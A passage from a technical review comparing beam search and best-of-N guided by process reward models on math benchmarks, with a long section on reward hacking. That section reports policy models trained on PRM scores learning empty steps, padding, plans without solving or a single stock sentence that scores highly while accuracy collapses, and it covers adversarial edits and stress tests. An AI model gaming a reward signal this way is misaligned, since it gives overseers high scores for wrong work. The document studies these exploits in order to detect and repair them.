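Finally, an average over all problems can hide opposite effects on easy and hard ones. Snell and colleagues divided problems into five equal-sized groups by the policy model's success rate, which predicted the value of a search better than the human-assigned difficulty levels in MATH. Liu and colleagues use fixed thresholds on the success rate instead, because they argue that equal-sized groups mean little for a strong model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so about four-fifths of its second-hardest group would be problems it solves that often.

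### Budget and difficulty

In 2024, Snell and colleagues published an influential early comparison of beam search and best-of-N. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* as the policy model on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. They trained the PRM on the policy model's own continuations, so its scores estimated that model's chance of success. Both methods used the same PRM and the same weighted vote at the end.

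Beam search was more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was less accurate. Snell and colleagues think this happened because the search exploited errors in the PRM.

They then compared the methods within each difficulty group, at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the easiest two groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-N. Neither method made meaningful progress on the hardest group.

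On an easy problem, most independent solutions are already right, so a few wrong ones that the PRM overrates can't easily overturn a weighted vote. A search, however, can drop the right solutions before they reach the vote. On a harder problem, a small independent sample may contain no right solution, whereas a search has to find only one good step at a time. If the policy model almost never writes a good step, the PRM has no good steps to select.

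Choosing the better method for each difficulty group and budget was nearly as accurate with 16 solutions per problem as best-of-N was with 64. But Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each problem, eight times the largest search budget, and did not count the compute this took. They also tried estimating difficulty from the PRM's average score on those attempts, which requires no answer key. This version takes just as much compute, and its advantage shrank at larger budgets.

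Some later results don't show an early lead that fades. Joo and Klabjan compared the methods at budgets of 16 and 64 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Their beam search generated four possible next steps for each partial solution it kept.

| Policy model | Problems | Best-of-16 | Beam search, 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
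| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

With Phi, the larger budget helped beam search more than it helped sampling. At a budget of 64, beam search was also ahead on both sets of problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. With Qwen, it was ahead on none of the four sets at that budget. Most of these differences are small. The 0.6-point lead on MATH-500 is a difference of three problems, and each AIME set has only 30 problems.

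In one matched comparison, PRM guidance never beat reranking finished solutions. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly filling in masked words. On GSM8K, reranking led by 4.5 points with two candidates, 10.0 with eight and 12.7 with 32. However, the reranking used an ORM, so the comparison changed the verifier as well as the method. It is also unclear how well results from a diffusion model apply to models that write from left to right.

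### What a search throws away

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang compared the coverage of guided beam search with that of the same number of independent solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policy models and guided the search with either a PRM or an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which learns only from final answers. The policy model generated eight candidate next steps for each partial solution the search kept, and the beam width ranged from 1 to 32.

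On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led independent sampling by more than 20 points with one returned solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. It trailed by much more on MATH. The table shows the search's coverage minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

| MATH level | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions |
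|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |

These comparisons match the number of solutions returned, but the search generates about eight times as much text. When each method returns one solution, the search is therefore only beating a single unselected attempt, and best-of-8 would have been a fairer baseline. A search that considered 256 candidates at every step covered fewer problems than 32 independent attempts, and the gap would be larger at equal compute.

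Search fell further behind independent sampling on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out level 5, search's deficit on that level at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points with the OVM, but only from 37.8 to 39.1 with the PRM. Yu and colleagues also conclude that the flaw gets worse with difficulty. The table broadly supports this, but part of the trend is unavoidable because either method can solve most level 1 problems, which leaves little room for a gap.

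To find out why the searches missed correct solutions, they examined failed OVM-guided searches with a beam width of 8 and a pool of 64. They completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the policy model wrote no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if the pool contained valid candidates but the search kept none. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems.

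The exact share depends on the set-up. With 16 completions, a partial solution that succeeds 5% of the time looks invalid in 44% of cases, so the analysis may have counted some selection failures as generation failures. A large pool also makes generation failures rare. If 5% of candidates are valid, a pool of 64 contains no valid candidate only 4% of the time, compared with 66% for a pool of 8. Generation failures would probably account for a larger share in a small search. Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for PRM-guided search, but they expect a similar result.

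A second test examined only the first selection, using pools of up to 256 candidate steps. With larger pools, more problems had at least one valid first step among the candidates, but the verifier kept a valid one only slightly more often, and sometimes less often. Keeping more candidates narrowed this gap, but it remained large even with a beam width of 16. The verifier failed most often when few candidates were valid, which is when search should be most useful.

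### The choice of PRM and policy model

Snell and colleagues trained a PRM for their own policy model, but most people who build a search will download one trained on another model's solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this second case, using policy models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and budgets of 4 to 256.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, the searches improved markedly as the budget grew when a Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math PRM guided them. With the Math-Shepherd PRM or either of two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, the searches did worse than majority voting, which uses no PRM. Best-of-N usually worked better than search with those weaker PRMs. Liu and colleagues explain that a PRM scores text unlike its training data inaccurately, and that a search acts on those scores at every step and can get stuck on a poor path.

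The nominal budget was also misleading. With the same policy model and $N$, the search generated nearly twice as many tokens with one RLHFlow PRM as with the other.

The policy model mattered as much as the PRM. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, search beat best-of-N for the small models but lost to it for the large ones. The table shows how much room for improvement either method had. Its last column gives the best result Liu and colleagues report for each policy model with a PRM.

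| Policy model | One attempt | Majority voting | Best result with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The PRM's advantage over majority voting shrinks from 29 points to 5 as the policy model grows. But the results in the column don't use equal compute. The 91.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model came from a 72-billion-parameter PRM, which needs about ten times as many operations to read a token as the policy model needs to write one. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the result was 88.0%. Someone who had to choose the PRM and the method in advance would probably also do a little worse than the best combination.

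### A strong policy model on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues also compared search with best-of-8 on their 23 sets of problems, using the same Qwen policy model and PRM as in their test of aggregation rules. The p-values come from a paired test across the sets, and values above 0.05 mean the difference from best-of-8 could easily be due to chance.

| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 |
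|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8% | 0.126 |
| Greedy search, six options per step | 71.6% | 0.043 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | 71.2% | 0.987 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 |

No tree search beat best-of-8 overall. Beam search did better than best-of-8 on 8 sets, worse on 12 and equally well on 3, even though it generated as much text as best-of-20 would have.

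One set, the science questions of MMLU, pulls down the average for MCTS. MCTS scored 31.7% on it, while every other method except best-first search scored at least 69%. That looks more like an error in the run or in extracting the answers than a failure of the search. Without this set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, so MCTS probably matched best-of-8, though it used much more compute.

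At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so selecting with the PRM gave an accuracy about 7 points below what perfect selection would have achieved. Cinquin and colleagues argue that the PRM scores unfinished solutions less reliably than finished ones, because the correlation between score and correctness is about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

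That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect value model would show one. Let $V$ be the exact probability of success after a given step, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their correlation is then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(V, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(V)}{\mathrm{SD}(Y)}$$

where SD is the standard deviation across partial solutions. Suppose half of all solutions end up right. If late steps have values of 0.25 or 0.75, equally often, the correlation is 0.5. If early steps have values of 0.315 or 0.685, it is 0.37. The scores are exact in both cases, but early in a solution less has been decided. For a search, the consequence is much the same whether the cause is a poor PRM or an undecided solution, since an early selection can't gain much.

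Cinquin and colleagues also found lower correlations on problem types outside the PRM's training data, which came from GSM8K and MATH. But unfamiliar problems can't be the whole explanation, because beam search scored lower than best-of-8 on MATH itself (86.7% versus 88.2%).

### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Source of the PRM's training solutions | Candidates per step in the search | Independent solutions | Measure of success |
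|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | The policy model itself | Up to 256 | Up to 256 | Chosen answer |
| Yu and colleagues | The public Math-Shepherd dataset | 8 to 256 | 1 to 32 | Coverage |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly other models | 4 to 256 | 4 to 256 | Chosen answer |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Models of the same family | 24 in beam search | 8 | Chosen answer |

The measure of success explains the sharpest contradiction. Snell and colleagues found that search helps most on fairly hard problems, while Yu and colleagues found that it falls furthest behind sampling on hard problems. Suppose the policy model solves a problem in 3% of its attempts. Thirty-two independent attempts then have a 62% chance of including a right solution, and coverage counts one right solution as a full success. But there is usually only one, and it improves the final answer only if it is chosen over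 31 wrong ones. Sampling can therefore score well on coverage and still return a wrong answer. Coverage and accuracy are the same when only one solution is returned, and in that setting Yu and colleagues' search gained most on levels 2 to 4, much as Snell and colleagues would predict.

The range of budgets tested also matters, since a study that stops at 16 candidates may end before the search falls behind. The budget at which this happens varies, and Joo and Klabjan's search with Phi was still gaining on best-of-N at 64.

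A good match between the PRM and the policy model can help, but it explains only some of the differences in results. Yu and colleagues trained their OVMs on the policy model's own solutions. At 32 solutions, OVM-guided search lost less coverage than PRM-guided search on MATH but more on GSM8K, where it trailed independent sampling by about 10 points, compared with about 5 for PRM-guided search. The RLHFlow PRMs were built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and guided that model poorly, while PRMs built from Qwen models guided it well. The PRM that Joo and Klabjan used, which Skywork built from a Qwen mathematics model, gave search a larger advantage with Phi than with Qwen. The PRM's accuracy on the text it scores probably matters more than whether it came from the policy model.

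Problem difficulty and the strength of the policy model can both be measured by how often the policy model succeeds without help. Parameter count is only a rough guide to this. Phi-3.5-mini has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but without sampling or search it solved 45.8% of MATH-500, against Qwen's 70.4%. Phi was the one that benefited from search at the larger budget. The policy model used by Cinquin and colleagues reached 87% on MATH by majority vote alone, so the other studies also suggest that search would help it little. The result from Cinquin and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence about less capable policy models.

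A weak policy model makes search more useful but also riskier, because noise in the step scores does more harm when few steps are viable. Search may still outperform independent sampling, depending on whether the weak policy hurts sampling even more.

There is little evidence from outside mathematics. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to score partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 against a rubric. Beam search improved as its pool grew from 4 to 20 candidates, but it did not always beat a single unguided answer, and with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions it did worse. Best-of-N improved consistently with $N$. The scoring model had access to the rubric, an advantage that most real systems wouldn't have.

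### A pilot comparison

The result depends on many details, so anyone considering a search should test it on their own models and problems. The test needs about 500 problems with known answers, similar to those the system will face.

1. Fix what the two methods share, including the policy model, the prompt, the PRM, the length limits and the rule for choosing the answer. Tune the beam width and other settings on half of the problems and keep the other half for the comparison.
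2. Draw 64 independent solutions to each problem and save them with their PRM scores. Random subsets of these solutions give the coverage, the majority vote and the best-of-N accuracy at every smaller budget, with no further generation.
3. Draw another 16 solutions to each problem to measure difficulty. Liu and colleagues' thresholds, success rates of 50% and 10%, are a reasonable start. Reusing the first 64 would bias the result, because problems on which sampling was unlucky would look hard, and sampling would then look too weak on hard problems.
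4. Compare coverage with the accuracy of the chosen answer. If coverage is high and accuracy lags, the policy model already finds the right solutions, and a better verifier or voting rule may be a cheaper remedy than search. If coverage is low even with 64 solutions, a search has more to offer, provided that the policy model writes some good steps.
5. Run the search with pools of 4, 16 and 64 candidates, at least three times each with different random seeds. Record the tokens that the policy model writes, the tokens that the PRM reads (including any it rereads) and the running time.
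6. Convert the tokens into operations with the $2PT$ estimate. Then compare each search with the best-of-N and majority-vote accuracy that the same number of operations would buy. If the PRM rereads everything, this may take more than 64 independent solutions.
7. Compare the methods problem by problem within each difficulty group. If only one of the two methods is right on 10% of the 250 held-out problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 3-point lead could be luck. Resampling the problems to get an error bar leaves out the variation between runs, as Hariri and colleagues warn, which is why the repeated runs matter.
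8. Use the search only for the groups in which it wins, and count the cost of recognising them. One cheap method would be to draw four independent solutions first, accept the answer if all four agree and start a search only if they don't. Hariri and colleagues describe similar stopping rules for independent sampling. Four solutions can also agree on a common mistake, so the pilot should check how often that happens.

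## Recognising steps that score well without advancing the solution

Snell and colleagues suspected that beam search falls behind at large budgets because it exploits errors in the PRM. An *exploit* is a feature of the text that raises the score without making the solution more likely to be right. Researchers have documented several, most of them by editing finished solutions or training a policy model on the scores, and only a few in search itself.

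### Edits, search and training

The simplest way to look for exploits is to make a predefined change to a finished solution and score it again. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used rewordings and planted errors, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) used padding and false conclusions. Such edits show that a PRM overrates some text, but not that any policy model would write it.

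Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure, because it changes the policy model until it writes whatever scores well. Tiwari and colleagues also trained policy models this way. So did Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Summation*, the paper behind PURE's PRM.

Search can only pick from steps the policy model already writes. Choosing one of $N$ candidates makes a given kind of step at most $N$ times as likely. Suppose the policy model writes an empty sentence once in 1,000 steps. A search that makes ten selections, each from 16 candidates, has a 15% chance of generating at least one, and with 256 candidates the chance is 92%. If the model writes such a sentence once in a million steps, even the larger search has only a 0.3% chance. Training has no such limit, since every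 update can make the rewarded text more common. So if training exposes a weakness in the PRM, a search may still be unlikely to reach it.

The table lists the main patterns. The effects are in different units and don't form a ranking.

| Text pattern | Pressure | Scorer | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive steps with little information | Beam search | PRM trained on the policy model's own continuations | Not measured separately | Snell and colleagues |
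| Solutions of one or two steps | Beam search | The same PRM | Not measured separately | Snell and colleagues |
| Shorter or longer output, depending on the PRM | Search | Two RLHFlow PRMs | Nearly twice as many tokens with one as with the other | Liu and colleagues |
| Extra "checking" steps with a wrong answer | Fixed edits | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, average score | Score rises by up to 0.294 | Shihab and Afrin |
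| Many short, needless steps | Training | PRM with Monte Carlo labels, summed scores | 11.2% on MATH, against 30.6% without the PRM | Gao and colleagues |
| Planning without solving | Training | PURE's PRM, summed scores | Average accuracy falls from 39.5% to about 30% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Irrelevant or empty replies | Training | PURE's PRM, minimum score | Sets in at about update 270 | Cheng and colleagues |
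| Elaborate but flawed reasoning | Training | Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, last score | Score rises from 0.1 to over 0.8, accuracy peaks at 3–4% | Tiwari and colleagues |
| One empty, safe sentence | Training | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, minimum score | Score reaches 1.0, accuracy falls to 0% | Tiwari and colleagues |

### What has turned up in search

The evidence from search is limited. Snell and colleagues saw beam search produce repetitive, uninformative steps in some cases and solutions of only one or two steps in others. They print six selected examples with the PRM's score for each step, but they don't count how often either pattern occurs, so it is unknown how much of the lost accuracy these patterns explain. The loss itself is better established, because two other policy models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M, gave broadly the same results by difficulty. But a fall in accuracy shows only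 that the search selected worse solutions, and doesn't identify which feature of the text caused this.

A search may favour repetition because it selects partial solutions for their high scores, and part of each high score is probably luck. A step that adds nothing leaves the PRM with almost the same text to score, so the score stays high, whereas a step that advances the solution adds new text that could score low.

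Search may also favour very short solutions. If the software leaves finished solutions in the candidate pool, they keep their scores, while unfinished solutions must score highly again at every round. One overrated early answer can then outlast better solutions that take longer.

Some of Liu and colleagues' examples fit this account. In one, the solution has to simplify $\sqrt{242}$. The opening sentence, which only announces the method, scored 0.90, while the step that correctly simplifies the root to $11\sqrt{2}$ scored 0.53. A search that compared the two scores would rank the announcement above the simplification.

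Some overrated steps do have content, but it is wrong. In another example, a solution must find a side of a right triangle from the sine of an angle, but it divides the opposite side by the adjacent one instead of by the hypotenuse. That step scored 0.90, and everything after it, including the wrong answer, scored at least 0.97.

### Step length

The two RLHFlow PRMs in the table share a base model but were trained on solutions from different models. The Mistral solutions averaged 46.6 tokens per step and 237 per solution, while the DeepSeek solutions averaged 58.4 tokens per step and 333 per solution. Search guided by the PRM trained on the longer solutions produced nearly twice as much text as search guided by the other.

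Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data may have caused this preference. The DeepSeek steps were 25% longer and the solutions 41% longer, which is consistent with that explanation, but these differences are too small to account for a factor of two. The two sets of solutions also differ in more than length. A cleaner test would train two PRMs on the same solutions, divided into short steps for one and long steps for the other.

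In one of the paper's examples, both PRMs are used to guide a search for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer is 2220. The search with the Mistral-trained PRM used 890 tokens and returned 660. Its fourth step multiplies 220 by 3 and wrongly presents the result as a number written with only 0s and 2s. That step scored 0.87, the highest in the solution.

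The search with the DeepSeek-trained PRM used 2,419 tokens and reached 2220. Five of its ten steps test a number and rule it out, with scores between 0.85 and 0.91. A program that looked for repetitive steps would probably flag all five, but this solution found the answer by trying numbers in turn. A preference for longer text doesn't always affect accuracy either. Liu and colleagues found that searches with a Qwen2.5-Math PRM produced more text than searches with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and were about equally accurate, so the main drawback in that case was the extra compute.

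### What training brings out

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to write more and more steps, which shrank to single words and even emoji. In one solution, which had to find the tenth term of a sequence, the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, although none of them contained the work it named. Much later, the single-word step "nothing" scored 0.13. The total reward was 146, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps, since each can add at most 1.

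For a search, high-scoring empty steps matter more than absurd ones. The step "Nothing" scored only 0.13, which still increased the total reward in training because step scores were summed, but a search that ranks candidates by their latest score would drop it. "Establish formula" scored 0.96, so the same search could choose it over a step that contains a formula.

The PRM's labels help explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues labeled a step correct if any of eight continuations by a stronger model reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't hinder that model, so the step is labeled correct whenever the model can solve the problem. Only a measure of progress would give the step zero, as with the restated question in the flamingo example.

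The damage to the policy model came largely from summing the step rewards. When Gao and colleagues bounded the reward so that extra steps couldn't keep raising it, accuracy on MATH reached 31.4%, slightly higher than with a reward for correct answers alone.

Cheng and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a PRM that was good at finding errors. PURE's PRM had an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, just above the previous best of 56.5, but training on its summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates. The PRM scored planning steps higher than attempts to carry out the plan, so the policy model learned to write only the plan.

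Replacing the sum with the minimum delayed the problem until about update 270. By then, the policy model had improved considerably, reaching a peak average accuracy of 49.3% on five benchmarks, but it then began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a reply can't reflect the fact that nothing follows. In a search, more steps would usually follow, and an irrelevant opening would waste one step instead of replacing the solution. A policy model without this training would also rarely write such an opening.

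In other runs, the policy model put its whole solution into one step because the training formula subtracted a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps. Beam search has no such term, so this result doesn't support Snell and colleagues' finding of short solutions in their searches, despite the resemblance.

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With Skywork's PRM, the model wrote elaborate reasoning that was mostly wrong. With Qwen's PRM, it soon wrote the same sentence every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." These problems are far too hard for such a small model, so low accuracy was likely whatever the reward. The experiment clearly shows that scores can rise sharply without better answers, but it measures the harm done by the PRM less well than Gao and colleagues' experiment does.

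Ranking partial solutions by their lowest step score so far can also make a search prefer steps like the empty sentence to steps that make progress. For finished solutions, the minimum is a good defence against padding, because extra steps can't raise it. But suppose that during a search the lowest score so far is 0.95. An empty step that scores 0.99 leaves the minimum at 0.95, while a correct calculation that scores 0.90 lowers it to 0.90. The search keeps the empty step and faces the same choice in the next round. Multiplying the scores also favours the empty step. No study in the table tested this in a search, but it follows from how the scores are combined.

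### Does wordy or careful writing score better?

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores changed. They used the last score for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and the lowest score for Qwen's.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
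| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits, which preserve the mathematics, barely changed the scores. Extra words lowered them slightly. On this evidence, neither PRM generally gives wordy solutions higher scores.

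The training experiment seems to contradict this. Skywork's PRM gave the policy model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems a score of 0.641 after training, up from 0.246 before. The model hadn't trained on these problems. Rephrasing the solutions lowered the score to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain.

The two findings can both be true. The edits were made to ordinary solutions, whose wording had not been tuned to the PRM. Over hundreds of updates, training favoured wording that raised the PRM's score, and rephrasing then removed that wording. The experiments also used different Skywork PRMs. The edits were scored by the 7-billion-parameter model, while training used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which may be more sensitive to wording.

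The 43% figure needs care for two more reasons. First, Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rephrasing affects the untrained model's scores. If it lowered those scores too, by 0.05, the trained model's lead would shrink from 0.395 to 0.276, and wording would account for 30% of the gain instead of 43%. Second, the rest of the gain isn't better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. Much of it probably came from wrong content that the PRM also overrates.

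A search could gain much less from changes in wording. Rephrasing shifted the scores from Skywork's larger PRM with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores of 16 equally good candidates vary by that much, picking the highest-scoring one would add about 0.09 to the score. That is enough to decide between near-duplicates, but too little to make up for the low score of a step that the PRM rates as clearly wrong. The effect could be larger with the smaller PRM.

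Shihab and Afrin come closest to testing the effect of a careful tone. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and added text such as a confident conclusion, formal mathematical language or fake checks of the result. They counted an edit as an exploit if the wrong solution then scored higher than the correct original. When they averaged Qwen's step scores, they found 44 exploits across 107 problems, mostly from the fake checks.

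A control experiment suggests that the deceptive text's careful tone had little to do with the exploits. Shihab and Afrin replaced that text with plain filler and restatements of the goal, and these produced 47 exploits. Wrong answers without padding produced none. Any harmless text that scores above a solution's existing average will raise that average, as restatements could in the flamingo solution, so padding can work even if the PRM does not favour a careful tone.

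The effect was usually small, with the wrong solution gaining more than 0.1 on only 3.7% of the problems. A score can't exceed 1, so the largest gain, 0.294, required a correct solution that averaged 0.706 or less. Correct solutions that the PRM has underrated are therefore the most at risk of losing to a padded wrong one.

Other combinations of scorer and rule were less vulnerable. With the minimum rule, Qwen's PRM had one exploit on GSM8K and 19 on MATH-500, the largest of which raised the score by 0.020, compared with 0.232 with the average rule. An RLHFlow PRM scored many of the wrong solutions higher, but never by more than 0.005.

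Neither study ran a guided search, so nobody has measured how often careful-sounding steps displace useful ones in a beam. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to find token sequences that raise a PRM's score, but policy models would rarely generate such sequences, so we can learn little about search from these attacks.

### What a stress test can certify

Shihab and Afrin searched for edits with a *quality-diversity* method, which looks for many different exploits instead of the single worst one. They divided the edits into 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths, and kept the strongest exploit found in each. Their mathematics shows that repairing 24 of the 25 cells does not justify calling a PRM 96% safe.

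Let $g(c)$ be the largest gain that any edit in cell $c$ can achieve after the repair. Suppose $g(c)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in a share $\rho$ of the $M$ cells and at most $U$ in the others. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c g(c) \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

If 24 of 25 cells are repaired to 0.02 and the last is limited only by the maximum of 1, the average is at most 0.06, but the worst case is still 1. Coverage can limit the average and the number of cells that remain dangerous, but not how bad the worst one is, and maximising the score may lead a search to exactly that cell. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left an exploit with 62% of the original maximum gain.

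Bounding the worst-case gain requires knowing how far any possible edit can be from a tested one. If no tested edit gains more than $\varepsilon$, the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every edit is within $r$ of a tested one, then no edit gains more than $\varepsilon + Lr$. Shihab and Afrin estimated $L$ as 0.46 for Qwen's PRM. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit was 0.48 whether they counted 5 or 20 of the 25 cells as tested, and it fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

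The study doesn't present these figures as guarantees. Both inequalities need a true upper limit within each cell, and a search that finds nothing doesn't establish one. Two edits in the same cell can also have very different text, and many possible edits belong to none of the 25 cells. The study can therefore prove that an exploit exists and estimate how common the kinds of exploit it covers are on similar problems, but it can't certify that a PRM is safe to search with.

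The tests are still useful for finding faults to repair. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on exploits from one half of the problems and attacked it again on the other half. The number of problems with an exploit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repaired PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen edits instead worked at least as well. Random editing had also produced exploits in 12 of the 25 cells, compared with 10 for the quality-diversity search, so a simple script is enough for a test of this size.

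### Checks to run

The first step is to check that the scores really come from the PRM. When Shihab and Afrin tried to test a Skywork PRM, their software couldn't read its output and returned zero for every step. No edit could raise the score, so the PRM appeared to have no exploits, and they excluded the run. Scoring a few published examples and comparing the results with the published scores would catch such a fault.

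One way to compare score with accuracy is to run the search with pools of 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates on problems with known answers, and record the accuracy and average score of the chosen solutions. The score will nearly always rise with pool size. If accuracy levels off, the remaining problems may be too hard. The warning sign is accuracy falling while the score keeps rising, as happened in Cheng and colleagues' training runs.

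A sharper test compares independently sampled solutions with searched solutions to the same problems that have about the same score, such as between 0.90 and 0.95. If 80% of the independent solutions in that range are right but only 60% of the searched ones are, the search has led to text that the PRM overrates. Picking the top scorer from a larger independent sample wouldn't create this gap on any one problem, because it doesn't change how often solutions with a particular score are right.

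**Step and solution length.** Solutions found by search can be compared with independent solutions to the same problems on tokens per step, steps per solution and the share of solutions with only one or two steps. If these measures change as the pool grows, that suggests the scores are selecting for length. This may be harmless, and comparing the accuracy of long and short solutions helps to show whether it is.

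To detect repetition, Cheng and colleagues compare the text that follows each point in a solution with the text that follows every other point, and measure how long each pair stays identical. They treat solutions with a resulting score above 0.2 as highly repetitive. In one run, such solutions appeared among those with correct answers at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Withholding the reward from flagged solutions didn't help much, because the policy model learned to repeat itself in ways that the measure missed. A search that penalised exact repetition could likewise choose reworded repeats, so it is safer to use the measure to monitor the search than to include it in the score.

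Rewordings need a different test. One option is to flag steps that introduce no new number, formula or conclusion, and compare the policy model's success rate over 64 completions with each flagged step and 64 without it. If the success rates are near 50%, the difference for one step has a standard error of about 9 points, but averaging over 50 flagged steps reduces it to a little over 1 point. The average shows whether this kind of step makes progress, and steps like those in the multiples-of-30 example should pass.

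**Rescoring after a rephrase.** One test is to have a separate model reword the solutions that the search chose, then score them again. A random set of independent solutions is reworded and rescored too, since rephrasing may lower every score a little. If the chosen solutions' scores fall much more than the random set's, part of their original score came from their wording. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o confirm that each rewording kept the same operations and results, and they checked by hand any pair whose score moved by more than 0.5. Such checks matter because the rewording model may correct a mistake or introduce one.

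Rescoring each chosen solution under a question from another problem can help identify steps that score well without advancing the solution. A step that depends on the question should lose most of its score, while "let's solve this problem step by step" fits any question and should keep its score. The test is useful only for solutions that originally scored well, because a score near zero can't fall much further. Looking at the steps separately also helps, since a solution's lowest score can hide several empty steps that score highly.

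Tiwari and colleagues' results for this test are hard to interpret. They write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a swapped question, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen's largely misses it. But the average drop they report is smaller for Skywork (0.20) than for Qwen (0.32). Skywork's average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, also doesn't fit a typical drop of 0.8, so anyone choosing between these PRMs should repeat the test.

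Removing the question lowered Qwen's scores by only 0.07. Such a small drop is partly reasonable, because a solution often restates the question, and 12 + 18 = 30 is correct with or without the question. But the small drop also means that a high score from this PRM can be weak evidence that the solution answers the question.

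## Choosing between outcome, process and generative verifiers

Most of the PRMs that researchers have found to overrate bad steps are *discriminative verifiers*, which output a score directly from the text. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out a check of the reasoning before it gives a score, which often makes it better at finding errors. But a verifier that finds errors well on a fixed test may still guide a search badly. Even if it guides a small search well, it may not justify its compute at a larger budget.

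### How each type scores a partial solution

An ordinary ORM will score a partial solution, but nothing in its training determines what that score should be. An OVM's training does, because it gives every step the final answer's label. If ten training solutions begin with much the same step and six of them end correctly, the best prediction for that step is 0.6, which is its value for the models that wrote those solutions. An OVM can therefore guide a search without anyone labeling individual steps.

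A discriminative PRM scores each step as it reads. A generative PRM takes longer:

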